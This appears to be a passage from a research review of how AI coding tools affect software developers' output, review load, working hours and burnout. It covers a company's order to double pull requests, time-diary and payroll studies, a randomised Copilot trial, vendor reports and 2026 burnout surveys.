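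The samples may differ, and both companies sell products to software teams. People may also have stopped comparing their week with life before AI. A developer who was once impressed to finish a task in an hour may now consider an hour normal, especially if her manager does too. *Can AI actually lead to a heavier workload?*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a broader survey of 1,250 US workers, in which 31% said their workload had grown since their company introduced AI and 16% said it had shrunk.

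### Enthusiasts and people who leave

People who enjoy AI tend to use it more, so comparing heavy users with light users can make the tools look better than they are. If half of a team loves programming with agents and uses them daily, while the other half hates it and avoids them, the daily users will be happier with AI. Requiring the other half to use agents daily won't make them happy. Early volunteers may also be unusually enthusiastic, and some of their pleasure may come from novelty.

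People who leave distort the results in the same direction. If 50 of 100 developers are burned out, and 10 of those 50 quit while nobody else changes, the burnout rate among staff falls from 50% to 44%. A survey of current staff would show an improvement even though nobody feels better. The Lenny's Newsletter figures cover only people in work, so they can't show what happened to those who burned out and left.

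Temporary strain can still do lasting harm. A developer who gives up her career in the first year of a difficult rollout does not benefit if the job becomes pleasant later.

### How to tell whether the strain is passing

The competing views predict different paths for exhaustion after a company introduces AI. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean more exhaustion.

| What is happening | Before AI | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
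|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning strain that passes | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Lasting strain from supervising AI | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Targets that keep rising | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

At three months, the first two rows are identical, so a single early survey can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to measure the same people before the rollout and for at least two years after it, including those who quit. They would also need companies that introduced the tools at different times. If learning causes the strain, employees at the companies that started first should recover first. If everyone's exhaustion falls in the same month, the cause is more likely something outside the companies, such as the end of a wave of layoffs.

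Researchers would also need to record targets. If only teams with unchanged targets recovered, that would suggest that people can adapt to the tools but not to a constantly rising workload. Evidence of recovery should also show cynicism falling along with exhaustion, because people can get used to a pace and still come to despise the job.

A short improvement wouldn't be enough to show that the strain from AI will pass. Exhaustion would also have to stay low when the next tool arrives. *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (2026), which tracked what slowed developers down over time, found that technical obstacles came and went while dependence on other parts of the organisation persisted. According to the paper, apparent progress may be a temporary adaptation.

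## What an order to double output did at one software company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers an order to double productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests (PRs) per engineer per month. For a study that does not name the company, He et al. obtained its records up to April 2026. The records offer a rare chance to check whether an output target raises output and, if so, who does the extra work.

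The company was unusually well placed to increase its output with AI. It was young, encouraged experiments with AI, and paid for coding tools without capping the number of users or tokens. Its average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per active developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Companies that ration tokens, as Uber and Meta began to do in 2026, would probably gain less from a similar order.

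### How the researchers isolated the effect of AI

The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. He and his colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output, because the early AI users were already producing more PRs than non-users before they started using it. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in the same months, such as a reorganisation or a busy season.

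Their method, staggered difference-in-differences, uses other developers to remove those changes. Suppose Ana starts using AI in August and her monthly output rises from 20 PRs to 30, a factor of 1.5. Ben hasn't started, and his output rises from 20 to 24 over the same months, a factor of 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives an estimated AI effect of 1.25 times. "Staggered" means that people start in different months, so researchers can repeat the comparison many times. The order reached everybody on the same day, so they can't make this comparison for it or cleanly separate its direct effect from whatever else happened that summer.

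The method assumes that without AI, Ana's output would have followed the same path as Ben's. In support of this, He and colleagues found no significant upward trend in developers' output in the months before they adopted AI. But developers chose when to start using it. If Ana picked August because she was about to begin a project with many small, easy changes, the method would wrongly attribute some of her increase to AI.

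### How much output rose

The company reached its target early. By April 2026, ten months after the order, the average active developer was opening about 44 pull requests (PRs) a month, 2.09 times as many as the 21 in early 2025. On the company's own metric, which counts only merged PRs and includes engineers' idle months, output was 2.31 times its earlier level.

To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues fitted a model that is, in simplified notation,

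log *y* = *α* + *μ* + *βA* + *λ* log(1 + *L*).

Here *y* is a developer's PRs in a month, *α* is the developer's usual level, and *μ* is the effect of anything that changed for everyone that month. *A* is 1 once the developer uses AI and 0 before. *L* is the developer's total number of AI-written lines by the previous month. The estimate for *β* was 0.11, which means output rises about 12% when someone starts using AI. At the level of use reached in April 2026, the last term adds roughly another 0.27. The total of 0.38 corresponds to 1.46 times the original output.

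| What the estimate covers | Change in PRs |
|---|---|
| The order itself, after accounting for AI use | Little or none |
| A developer's first use of AI | About 12% more |
| First use plus accumulated use by April 2026 | About 1.5 times |
| Whole company, per active developer, April 2026 | 2.09 times |

The evidence for the 12% is stronger than the evidence for the gain from accumulated use. A developer who ships a lot also accumulates a lot of AI-written code, so high output may be partly a cause of heavy use rather than a result of it. The size of the gain also depends somewhat on the formula. Replacing the logarithm with other functions of accumulated use gave totals between 1.40 and 1.59 times.

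The result in the first row of the table suggests that the order worked mainly through the AI tools, and that telling people to produce more had little effect by itself. The order set off a wave of AI adoption, and He and colleagues call it a catalyst. Someone who felt pressed to meet the target may also have used AI more heavily, and that extra output would count as an effect of AI in the model.

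The full effect of AI probably lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The higher figure includes every cause of rising output, such as changes in who worked there and what they worked on. The lower figure leaves out any increase shared by all developers in the same month, and AI may have caused some of that increase too. For example, if an AI reviewer cleared non-users' pull requests faster, comparing users with non-users subtracts part of AI's effect. Some of the developers counted as non-users had also used AI themselves. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main tools, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made.

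Even the lower figure is uncertain. In estimates that track developers month by month after adoption, the gain was about 1.2 to 1.4 times, depending on the method. The strictest methods compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted AI, and the company had few of them left by early 2026.

Results from Microsoft are more modest. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* that engineers who adopted two coding agents early that year merged about 24% more PRs than they otherwise would have. Engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one, although they may have had easier work in those weeks. Microsoft engineers already had other AI tools, so this is only the gain from adding agents.

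### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

Developers don't seem to have raised their PR count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, the kind of gaming that Goodhart's law predicts. The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Going by titles, the number of PRs for new features grew by a factor of 2.1 and the number for bug fixes by 2.6, so developers weren't just adding routine updates.

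Larger PRs can still contain padding, because AI tools may write more lines than a task needs. The records also don't show what customers received. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found that autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. If the company's gains shrank similarly, its engineers delivered far less than twice as much as before, even though they doubled their PRs.

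Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. If managers set everyone the same target, an engineer who maintains old code has to make up most of the difference by working harder. Output rose by 27% for individual contributors, around 40% for senior and staff engineers, and 86% for managers, who had written little code before.

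### Who reviewed the extra code

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, more than output per developer, because the number of active developers also grew. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

The table below applies the company's ratios to an imaginary team that starts with 10 reviewers and 100 PRs a month.

| | Before the order | At the end |
|---|---|---|
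| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| PRs | 100 | 310 |
| PRs per reviewer | 10 | 21 |
| PRs with written comments from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| PRs approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
| PRs with no human review | 11 | 99 |

Per reviewer, the number of pull requests (PRs) with written comments barely changes, from 3.9 to 4.3, while the number approved without comment almost doubles, from 5 to 9.7. The company's actual reviewers followed the same pattern. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Automated AI review filled much of the gap, rising from 19% of PRs to 84%.

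Reviewers therefore had twice as many PRs to handle but probably didn't do twice as much careful reading. How much harder they worked depends on how closely they read the changes they approved without comment, which the records don't show. A reviewer who left no comments may have studied the change for half an hour or clicked "approve" after five seconds.

Developers who wanted a careful review had to wait longer for their code to be merged. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of PRs with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered, but only because more PRs bypassed this kind of review. Setting aside more time for reviewing when the target went up might have prevented some of the delay.

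Lighter review did not obviously reduce quality. Developers merged about the same share of PRs and did not revert more of them afterwards. Developers who submitted AI-made PRs opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more PRs for new features, so they seem to have been busier overall, not stuck repairing their own code. These checks would miss faults that surface a year later, as well as the lost chance to learn how a colleague's code works.

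Code review can become less thorough without an order to double output. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in open-source projects. They approved 28% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. The researchers suspect that people got used to approving, though they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) used the same collection of projects and also found that reviews became faster and less detailed. But reviews changed the same way in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. Some of the decline in review at the company might therefore have happened without either the order or the tools.

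### What reviewers elsewhere say about the load

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked Microsoft developers about their experience of code review, which PR records don't capture. They interviewed 24 people with heavy review loads and surveyed 2,590 others, although each survey question went to only some of them. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 56% felt more mentally drained by code review and 24% disagreed. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%.

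One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another complained that leaders think only about how fast AI writes code and forget the time it takes to check it. If reviewers at the anonymous company felt the same, many of its silent approvals came from people who would have liked to review the code properly. Approving code this way would strain conscientious engineers even if it saved them time.

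Most of the Microsoft respondents who had AI do some of the reviewing said it made their reviews better and faster, but they found it no easier to keep up with the volume than colleagues who didn't use it. People who are already overloaded may be more likely to use AI, which would hide some of its benefit.

The survey doesn't show how common these feelings are across the industry. Only about 9% of the people invited responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also had to remember what reviewing felt like before AI. Review volume has also grown outside Microsoft, though. In another survey of reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said more PRs needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

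### Working time

He and colleagues had no timesheets, so they looked at when developers opened pull requests, committed code and wrote reviews. They counted activity as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from a reference time based on each developer's weekday activity in 2024.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active days per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days per month | 0.3 | 0.6 |
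| Share of activity in off-hours | 7% | 11% |
| Time from first to last activity of the day | 4.7 hours | About 40 minutes longer |

All of these point to longer hours, but they overstate the change because every extra PR, commit or review adds a timestamp. Suppose a developer always works eight hours and her recorded activities fall at random times within them. With *n* activities in a day, the average time between the first and the last is 8 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) hours. That is 4.8 hours for four activities and 5.3 for five, so a fifth activity makes her day look about half an hour longer.

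The count of active days has the same flaw. A day that a developer spends planning isn't counted, but it is if she also merges a quick fix.

The off-hours share rose from 7% to 11% while total activity doubled, so off-hours events roughly tripled. If developers had done twice as much at their usual times, the share would have stayed at 7%. The pattern was similar when He and colleagues counted only opened PRs and written reviews, which AI agents at the company don't produce, so agents left running overnight don't account for it. The increase fits the Berkeley finding that work with AI extends into evenings and early mornings.

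The share doesn't measure how long people worked in the evening, because a one-click approval at 10 p.m. counts as much as a PR that took all evening to write. Timestamps are still a reasonable guide to when people work. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) compared commit times with chat activity at one company and found that they matched fairly well.

Longer hours can't explain most of the increase in output. PRs per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5, and extra active days account for at most about a fifth of the gain linked to AI by April 2026. The rest could come from tools doing more of the work or from people working harder each hour. A count of PRs can't separate the two, for the reason Green gave about output and effort.

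### Separating the target from the tools

He and colleagues did not measure morale or burnout, so their data cannot distinguish a developer who enjoyed doubling her output from one who dreaded going to work. The study supports a fairly strong conclusion about output, a weaker one about working time, and none about exhaustion or cynicism. The results also come from a single company with generous budgets and newer code than many competitors have. An older company could issue the same order and put its developers under the same pressure, but get much less output.

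A study of many companies would help, and the activity data for such a study already exists. Calendar and code records don't show how people feel, however. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines coding, task-tracking and calendar records from hundreds of software companies. It finds that coding agents make programmers more productive, but that longer reviews and more revisions keep some of the gain from reaching a company's output. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the November update covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies.

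To learn whether the tools or the targets cause the harm, researchers would need to compare companies that introduced similar tools with and without an output target. He and colleagues recommend the same comparison, but to find out how much of the output gain is genuine. Researchers would also need to track exhaustion and cynicism in the same people, including those who quit, and record how many hours people worked and how much of that time they spent reviewing.

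Random assignment would be better still, but few developers now want to work without AI in a control group. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that many refused to join its latest productivity experiment for this reason. It also couldn't reliably measure how long each task took people who ran several agents at once. An employer could avoid the refusals by giving every team the tools and randomly choosing which teams get a higher target. If exhaustion rose only in the teams with the higher target, management's target would be the cause. An equal rise in all teams would more likely come from the tools, provided that nothing else had changed across the company.

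## Whether AI lengthens working hours

Studies disagree about the size and even the direction of AI's effect on working hours. One finds that people in jobs exposed to AI were working almost four hours more a week within a year of ChatGPT's release, while another rules out an average change of more than 2%. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. The question of what to count also made the timestamps from the company that ordered a doubling hard to interpret.

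Suppose a salaried developer has a 40-hour contract but works 42 hours a week. After her team adopts AI, she adds three hours of coding in the evenings and half an hour of scattered prompting over lunch. AI summaries save her an hour of email, which she spends on other work. Her week has grown to 45.5 hours, but the usual measures would record it very differently.

| Measure | What it would record |
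|---|---|
| Payroll | 40 hours before and after, because nobody pays her for the evenings |
| Survey question about weekly hours | Perhaps 40 before and 45 after, since people round |
| Time diary | About 3 more hours, without most of the lunchtime prompts |
| Email log | 1 hour less |
| Commit timestamps | More evening activity, but no hours |

### What American time diaries found

Jiang and colleagues applied the linear-contract model to AI and tested its predictions with the American Time Use Survey, a government survey in which each person accounts for all of the previous day in 15-minute intervals. Their December 2025 draft covers 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023 and multiplies each person's daily figure by seven to get a weekly one.

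The survey has no questions about AI, so the researchers scored how exposed each occupation was to it. For the full period, they used a language model to compare the occupation's tasks with the text of about 9,000 heavily cited AI patents. For the year after ChatGPT's release, they used an existing score of how much ChatGPT could help with those tasks. They then compared an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure with one at the 75th.

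| Comparison | Extra work per week in the more exposed occupation |
|---|---|
| 2023 against 2022, after ChatGPT's release | 3.75 hours |
| 2004 to 2023, across occupations | 2.25 hours |
| 2004 to 2023, within occupations | 1.15 hours |

The estimate in the last row compares each occupation with itself as its exposure changed, which removes lasting differences between occupations, such as managers working longer than cashiers. The estimate then falls by about half, so much of the 2.25 hours seems to reflect the kinds of jobs that AI patents resemble. Over the same period, people in more exposed occupations lost leisure away from screens, such as relaxing and extra sleep, which helps people recover from work. Their time watching television and playing games hardly changed.

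The jump of 3.75 hours a week in 2023 is about 11% of the average person's working time, which looks too large for ChatGPT alone to explain. If 40% of workers in the more exposed occupation and 10% in the less exposed one used it that year, and only users worked longer, each user would have needed to work 12.5 extra hours a week to produce the gap. Non-users may have worked longer too, but the estimate probably includes something else that affected office jobs in 2023, such as employers calling remote staff back to the office. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.9 to 6.6 hours.

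The longer series has a different problem, which is that it counts a wide range of technologies as AI. Jiang and colleagues' examples of influential patents include Apple's touchscreen gestures and a doorbell communication system. Smartphones may well have lengthened the working day, but that would be weak evidence about whether coding agents do the same.

The biggest limitation for technology workers is that the main sample excludes the technology sector. The researchers removed about 6,900 people because they wanted to study industries that use AI rather than those that invent it. The sample therefore includes a programmer at a bank but not one at a software company. The score also measures exposure to AI rather than use of it, so the bank's programmer gets the same score whether she uses AI agents all day or her employer bans them.

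The researchers also looked at occupations where people already worked at least 45 hours a week, and found no increase in hours after ChatGPT's release. They conclude that AI mainly adds hours for people with more manageable schedules. But that group had only 925 diaries, and the margin of error ranges from roughly 19 fewer hours to 15 more, so readers can learn almost nothing from the result about people with long weeks.

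### Monitoring and bargaining power

Many employers began using software to monitor staff who worked from home during the pandemic, and Jiang and colleagues used this change to test whether monitoring lengthens hours. They scored 65 occupations that can be done remotely on how much AI surveillance could help employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers. After 2020, the working week grew by 2.2 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this score than in one at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such difference.

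The comparison with the self-employed is a good idea, but they make up only a tenth of respondents, so a change among them would be harder to detect. The score also measures whether employers could monitor a job, and the diaries don't show whether they did. Jobs that software can easily monitor probably involve a lot of computer work, and the pandemic changed that work in other ways, for example by replacing short conversations in the office with video calls.

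Bargaining power seems to make a large difference. Dissatisfied workers can leave more easily where employers have many vacancies relative to their staff. In the quarter of places and occupations with the most vacancies by this measure, the change in hours linked to AI that complements people's work was 2.9 hours lower than in other jobs, which more than cancelled the increase of about 2 hours found there. A second measure of bargaining power, based on whether many employers or only a few hired for the occupation, gave a weaker result in the same direction.

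Within occupations, the same rise in exposure to complementary AI was associated with about 2.3% higher hourly pay, so some people may have worked longer because the pay was better. Employees' ratings of work-life balance on Glassdoor, a site where people review their employers, fell as general AI exposure rose, but by only 0.025 points on a five-point scale.

If bargaining power does limit hours, developers have less protection than they had a few years ago. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report that unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and May 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, the largest of which is software developers. It rose by about 0.4 points in the less exposed half of the occupations they ranked. People in the most exposed jobs also became less likely to change employers. A developer who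 sees few openings elsewhere will find it harder to refuse evening work.

### Hours after language models arrived

Ahn and Carollo, economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, also studied working hours, using about 7.9 million responses to the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. They kept technology companies in the sample. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI, and they measured each industry's adoption of AI by the share of its job advertisements that listed AI skills.

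The table gives the regression's estimated difference in weekly hours for someone one standard deviation above average on each score. The last row is the sum of the first two.

| Score | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher exposure | +0.66 hours | +0.52 hours |
| Higher adoption | −0.31 hours | −0.13 hours |
| Both | +0.35 hours | +0.39 hours |

The paper emphasises the first row, in which AI's positive effect on hours weakened after language models arrived. Ahn and Carollo think this reflects weaker demand for exposed workers. However, the effect weakened by only eight minutes a week, and the effect in the adoption row moved in the opposite direction. Relative to the average, someone high on both scores, as many developers at software companies would be, worked about two minutes longer than before.

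The figures before 2023 also don't show an effect of language models, because hardly anyone used them at work then. The exposure score describes only what the models can do. People in the exposed occupations already worked longer. Only the change between the table's columns could show an effect of language models, and it is tiny.

That is hard to reconcile with a jump of 3.75 hours a week. The two studies use different exposure scores, and the household survey could miss a small increase that a diary would catch, because some people round their hours to 40. The diaries also cover only one year after ChatGPT's release, while the survey runs to 2026. But if exposed workers had added nearly four hours a week and kept working them, a survey this large should have picked up some of the increase. It is therefore safer to take the diary figure as a sign of the direction of change outside the technology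 sector, and it would be wrong to treat it as a lasting increase in everyone's hours.

### A randomised trial and Danish payroll records

Neither American study observed who used AI. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) did, and it also assigned access at random. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave half of 7,137 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot (not GitHub Copilot), an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. Microsoft's activity logs recorded what the workers did for six months.

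| Activity | Average before | Change with access | Change for regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 hours a week | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 hours a week | −18 minutes | −50 minutes |
| Video meetings | 5.2 hours a week | No clear change | No clear change |

Regular users, those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, replied to about as many conversations as before, so they weren't just ignoring their inboxes. Meetings didn't get shorter, even though people used Copilot most often in them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests that better summaries may make meetings more useful and lead people to move more work into them. Dillon and colleagues favour the explanation that people can change how they handle email on their own but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting.

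The trial is the best evidence that an AI tool can reduce evening work. But it didn't measure total working time, so people may have spent the saved hours on other work. The typical participant had only one close colleague with access, so managers had little reason to raise a whole team's targets, and the trial tested the tool without most of the management pressure. Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers, though the random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

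Danish government data include the total working hours that the trial missed, though only recorded hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of about 25,000 workers at the end of 2024 to monthly government records of pay and hours. The sample covers 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers. The study compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

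Chatbots had no measurable effect on recorded working hours in Denmark up to December 2024. The estimates rule out an average change above 2%, or about 45 minutes in the standard 37-hour week. There was also no measurable effect among daily users or in any single occupation. Comparisons of whole workplaces showed the same result, which is important because a raised target could lengthen the hours of people who never use chatbots.

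An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reports an average time saving of 3%, or a little over an hour a week. In the 2026 version, 85% of users said they put saved time into other tasks, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. This is consistent with a working week that stays the same length but possibly contains more work.

Humlum and Vestergaard, university economists with no AI product to sell, specify in their abstract that their finding concerns recorded hours. The records come from the tax authorities and may show only a salaried developer's contracted hours, even if she works unpaid until midnight. They also end before coding agents became common.

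### What companies that track work report

More recent figures on developers come from companies that sell tools for measuring work. One of them, Multitudes, studied more than 500 developers and published its report in late 2025. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests on average and made 19.6% more commits outside their usual working hours.

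Output rose faster than out-of-hours commits, so the 19.6% increase in those commits could mean that developers worked longer evenings, or that they worked the same evenings with a faster tool. If total commits grew in line with merged pull requests, a developer who started with 10% of commits out of hours would have ended with about 9.4%. At the company that ordered a doubling, by contrast, the out-of-hours share rose.

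Lauren Peate, the founder of Multitudes, told Scientific American that people described in interviews a pressure to get more done, which appeared to be contributing to longer hours. The report doesn't prove that AI caused the longer hours. Multitudes also sells ways to spot trouble in engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about such trouble.

ActivTrak, which sells software that monitors what employees do on their computers, found larger increases. It compared 10,584 users in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Burleigh (2026) reported the results for Fortune in March, in *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees*. Time on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and on business management tools by 94%. Every category rose by at least 27%.

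The categories behind these numbers probably cover only part of the working day. If they covered all of an eight-hour day, growth of at least 27% in each would make the day longer than ten hours, and Burleigh reports no such increase. She also reports that focused work fell by 2%. Some categories may have started from a few minutes, and going from 5 minutes in a program to 15 is a 200% increase.

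ActivTrak's email result also contradicts the Copilot trial, in which time spent on email fell. The trial deserves more trust because it assigned access to Copilot by lottery. ActivTrak concludes that "AI does not reduce workloads", but a new project or role could explain both why its users adopted AI and why they had more messages.

Other vendors report that AI saves developers time, but time saved on a task doesn't mean a shorter week, as the Danish workers show. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that developers saved an average of 3.9 hours a week in early 2026, and that daily users saved 4.7. DX sells analytics to engineering managers who want to show that their AI spending pays off. Where such figures rest on developers' own estimates, METR warns that these can be quite unreliable.

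### Very long weeks at AI start-ups

Some AI start-ups advertise a "996" schedule, a term from China's technology industry for working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours in total. These advertisements show what founders want and which applicants they hope to attract, but not how long employees stay at the office, how much of that time they work, or how many leave within months. An employee's account of sleeping at the office is better evidence about that office, though the news rarely covers people who work ordinary weeks.

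Even accurate timesheets from these companies wouldn't be enough to show that AI tools lengthen hours. Founders worked very long weeks before ChatGPT, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to do the same. Competition to build AI products can also keep people at work, whether or not they use AI themselves.

Employees at such companies could also work extreme hours without changing the average much. If 2% of developers went from 42 hours a week to 72, the average for all developers would rise by only 36 minutes. The anecdotes could therefore be true even if national surveys show little change, but they can't be used to predict a typical developer's hours.

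### What technology workers' hours could be doing

These measurements don't rule out an increase of an hour or two in the average technology worker's week. Payroll records could miss that much unpaid work, and rounding in a household survey could hide some of it. A lasting rise of four hours across the industry looks unlikely, because the survey that includes technology companies shows almost no change. There is also little evidence of shorter weeks. Only the Copilot trial found less evening work, and it measured only email.

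The average may also hide opposite changes. Developers whose targets stayed the same could be finishing earlier while others work late to meet higher ones. The off-hours activity at the company that ordered a doubling is consistent with developers working late to meet higher targets, but it doesn't show whether those with unchanged targets are finishing earlier.

Adding technology workers back into the time diaries would be an easy first step, but there are too few of them to settle the question. Jiang and colleagues removed 6,900 people, or about 350 a year. Each diary covers a single day, which could be a Sunday or the day before a deadline, so the hours vary enormously. With about 350 diaries a year, chance alone could move the average by around four hours from one year to the next. Reliably detecting a one-hour change would take more than 14,000 diaries in each year.

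Following the same developers for whole weeks would take far fewer people, because each person could be compared with their own earlier weeks. Such a study could be part of the long-term research needed to study exhaustion if it added diaries that cover evenings and weekends and logs of when people used AI. Computer logs could capture two-minute prompts that people leave out of their diaries, as long as researchers separate a person's activity from that of an agent running overnight.

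## Whether burnout is rising among developers, and what explains it

Developers can burn out in a 40-hour week, and they can work longer without burning out if they recover in between, so hours alone don't show whether burnout is rising. Researchers have to ask people how they feel. Several surveys did so in 2026, but each asked a different question, and the largest relied on volunteers.

### What the 2026 surveys measured

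Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 18,876 people who answered a question about job satisfaction, 33% were unhappy at work, 22% were happy and 45% were "complacent". Stack Overflow reports more unhappy and fewer happy developers than in 2025. The survey's headline results do not include a burnout rate, and an unhappy developer may be bored or underpaid without being burned out.

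The decline disappears when 2026 is compared with 2024. Uspenski, in *80% of developers are unhappy*, reported on Stack Overflow's 2024 survey of more than 65,000 people. The 80% in the headline appears to combine the unhappy with the complacent, and the same sum for 2026 is 78%. Dissatisfaction was therefore about as common in 2024, before Shopify, Meta and Amazon began pressing their staff to use AI, as it was in 2026.

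Changes in the survey make even the one-year comparison doubtful. The 2025 edition had 62 questions and more than 49,000 responses, according to a copy of the survey's front page in etothet's *2026 Annual Stack Overflow Dev Survey* (2026). The 2026 edition had 103 questions, and only 61% of respondents answered the one about job satisfaction. The share working in an organisation of one rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Stack Overflow's results page presents this as a move into self-employment, but *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that about the same share as before called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed. Different answer options or a different mix of respondents could explain the rise, and a different mix could also have changed the happiness figures.

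In Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), 62% of the 5,463 developers who took part between July and September had experienced burnout at some point in their careers, the same proportion as in 2025. But this figure changes little even in a bad year, because developers who burn out again are already counted. Suppose 62 of 100 developers have burned out before. During the next year, 20 of those 62 burn out again, and 4 of the other 38 burn out for the first time. Although 24 people burn out that year, the figure rises only from 62% to 66%. If newcomers replace a few retiring veterans, it may not rise at all.

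Devographics also asked, for the first time, which symptoms people had experienced "recently". Its published results list no "none" option, so developers without symptoms may have skipped the question. About 18% of participants did not answer it, compared with 2% for a question about workplace problems that did offer "none". The last column below counts everyone who skipped the symptoms question as having no symptoms.

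| Recent experience | Share of the 4,484 who answered | Share of all 5,463 |
|---|---|---|
| Less motivation or interest | 66% | 54% |
| More cynicism about work or the industry | 60% | 49% |
| Emotionally drained after work | 57% | 47% |
| Less sense of accomplishment | 50% | 41% |
| Trouble disconnecting from work | 33% | 27% |

By either count, about half of these developers had recently felt drained, and more had lost motivation. The results can't show whether this is worse than in 2025, how many people had all three parts of burnout together, or for how long. "Recently" could mean last week or months ago. DORA avoids that ambiguity by asking about the previous three months.

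Another survey result shows how much answer options matter. Among problems developers had faced in their careers, boredom rose from tenth place, just below "none", to fourth, with 54%. A whole career's experience can't change that much in a year, so Devographics almost certainly changed the options.

The highest burnout figure comes from Ensono, a technology services company that surveyed 1,500 women in technology in the US, UK and India. Tech Times UK's *The Hidden Cost of AI?* (2026) reports that 87% had some level of burnout, including 27% who were less than "moderately" burned out, so 60% is a better figure to compare with other surveys. *Women at Work 2026* (2026), a CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll of working women in general, found that 45% felt burned out. The gap may reflect differences in industry, country or question wording. Ensono surveyed no men, so its figures can't show whether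 women in technology are more burned out than their male colleagues.

Respondents also differ from one survey to the next. Around half of the State of Devs respondents had a positive opinion of AI, compared with 62% in Stack Overflow's survey. The two surveys used different scales, but they probably also reached different kinds of developers. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security workers, found that technology professionals were mostly satisfied with their jobs, though burnout was still widespread.

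The clearest rise is the 11-point increase in the Lenny's Newsletter survey, but few of its respondents were engineers. Burnout may also be rising well outside technology. Eagle Hill Consulting's *U.S. Worker Burnout Climbs to 57 Percent* (2026) found in November that a growing share of all US employees reported burnout. If, for example, burnout rises by 11 points among technology workers and by 6 among everyone else, causes specific to technology need to explain only 5 points. Burnout among developers has probably risen since 2025, but no survey has shown this with the same question, a recent time frame and a comparable sample.

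### What the 442-developer model found

Feng, Afroz and Sarma used the Job Demands-Resources model to test which working conditions are associated with burnout. They surveyed developers by email in 56 open-source communities, some built around projects from companies such as Microsoft and Google, and kept 442 of 688 responses. About 90% of the respondents were men, and 81% had at least six years' experience.

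Respondents rated four statements about burnout from 1 to 5: whether their workload was manageable, whether they felt mentally and physically exhausted, whether they had lost interest in their work, and whether they felt secure about their future at the company. They also rated statements about demands and resources, and one about whether they felt positive about using AI.

The researchers then fitted a structural equation model. Such a model first combines answers into a score for something nobody can observe directly, such as burnout, and then estimates how the scores relate to one another. In simplified form, the result was

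*B* = 0.398*D* − 0.360*R* − 0.246*A* + *u*.

Here *B* is burnout, *D* is job demands, *R* is job resources, *A* is a favourable view of AI, and *u* is everything the model leaves out. All scores are in standard deviations from the average.

| Factor | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job demands | 0.398 | 0.313 to 0.483 |
| Job resources | −0.360 | −0.445 to −0.278 |
| Favourable view of AI | −0.246 | −0.334 to −0.148 |

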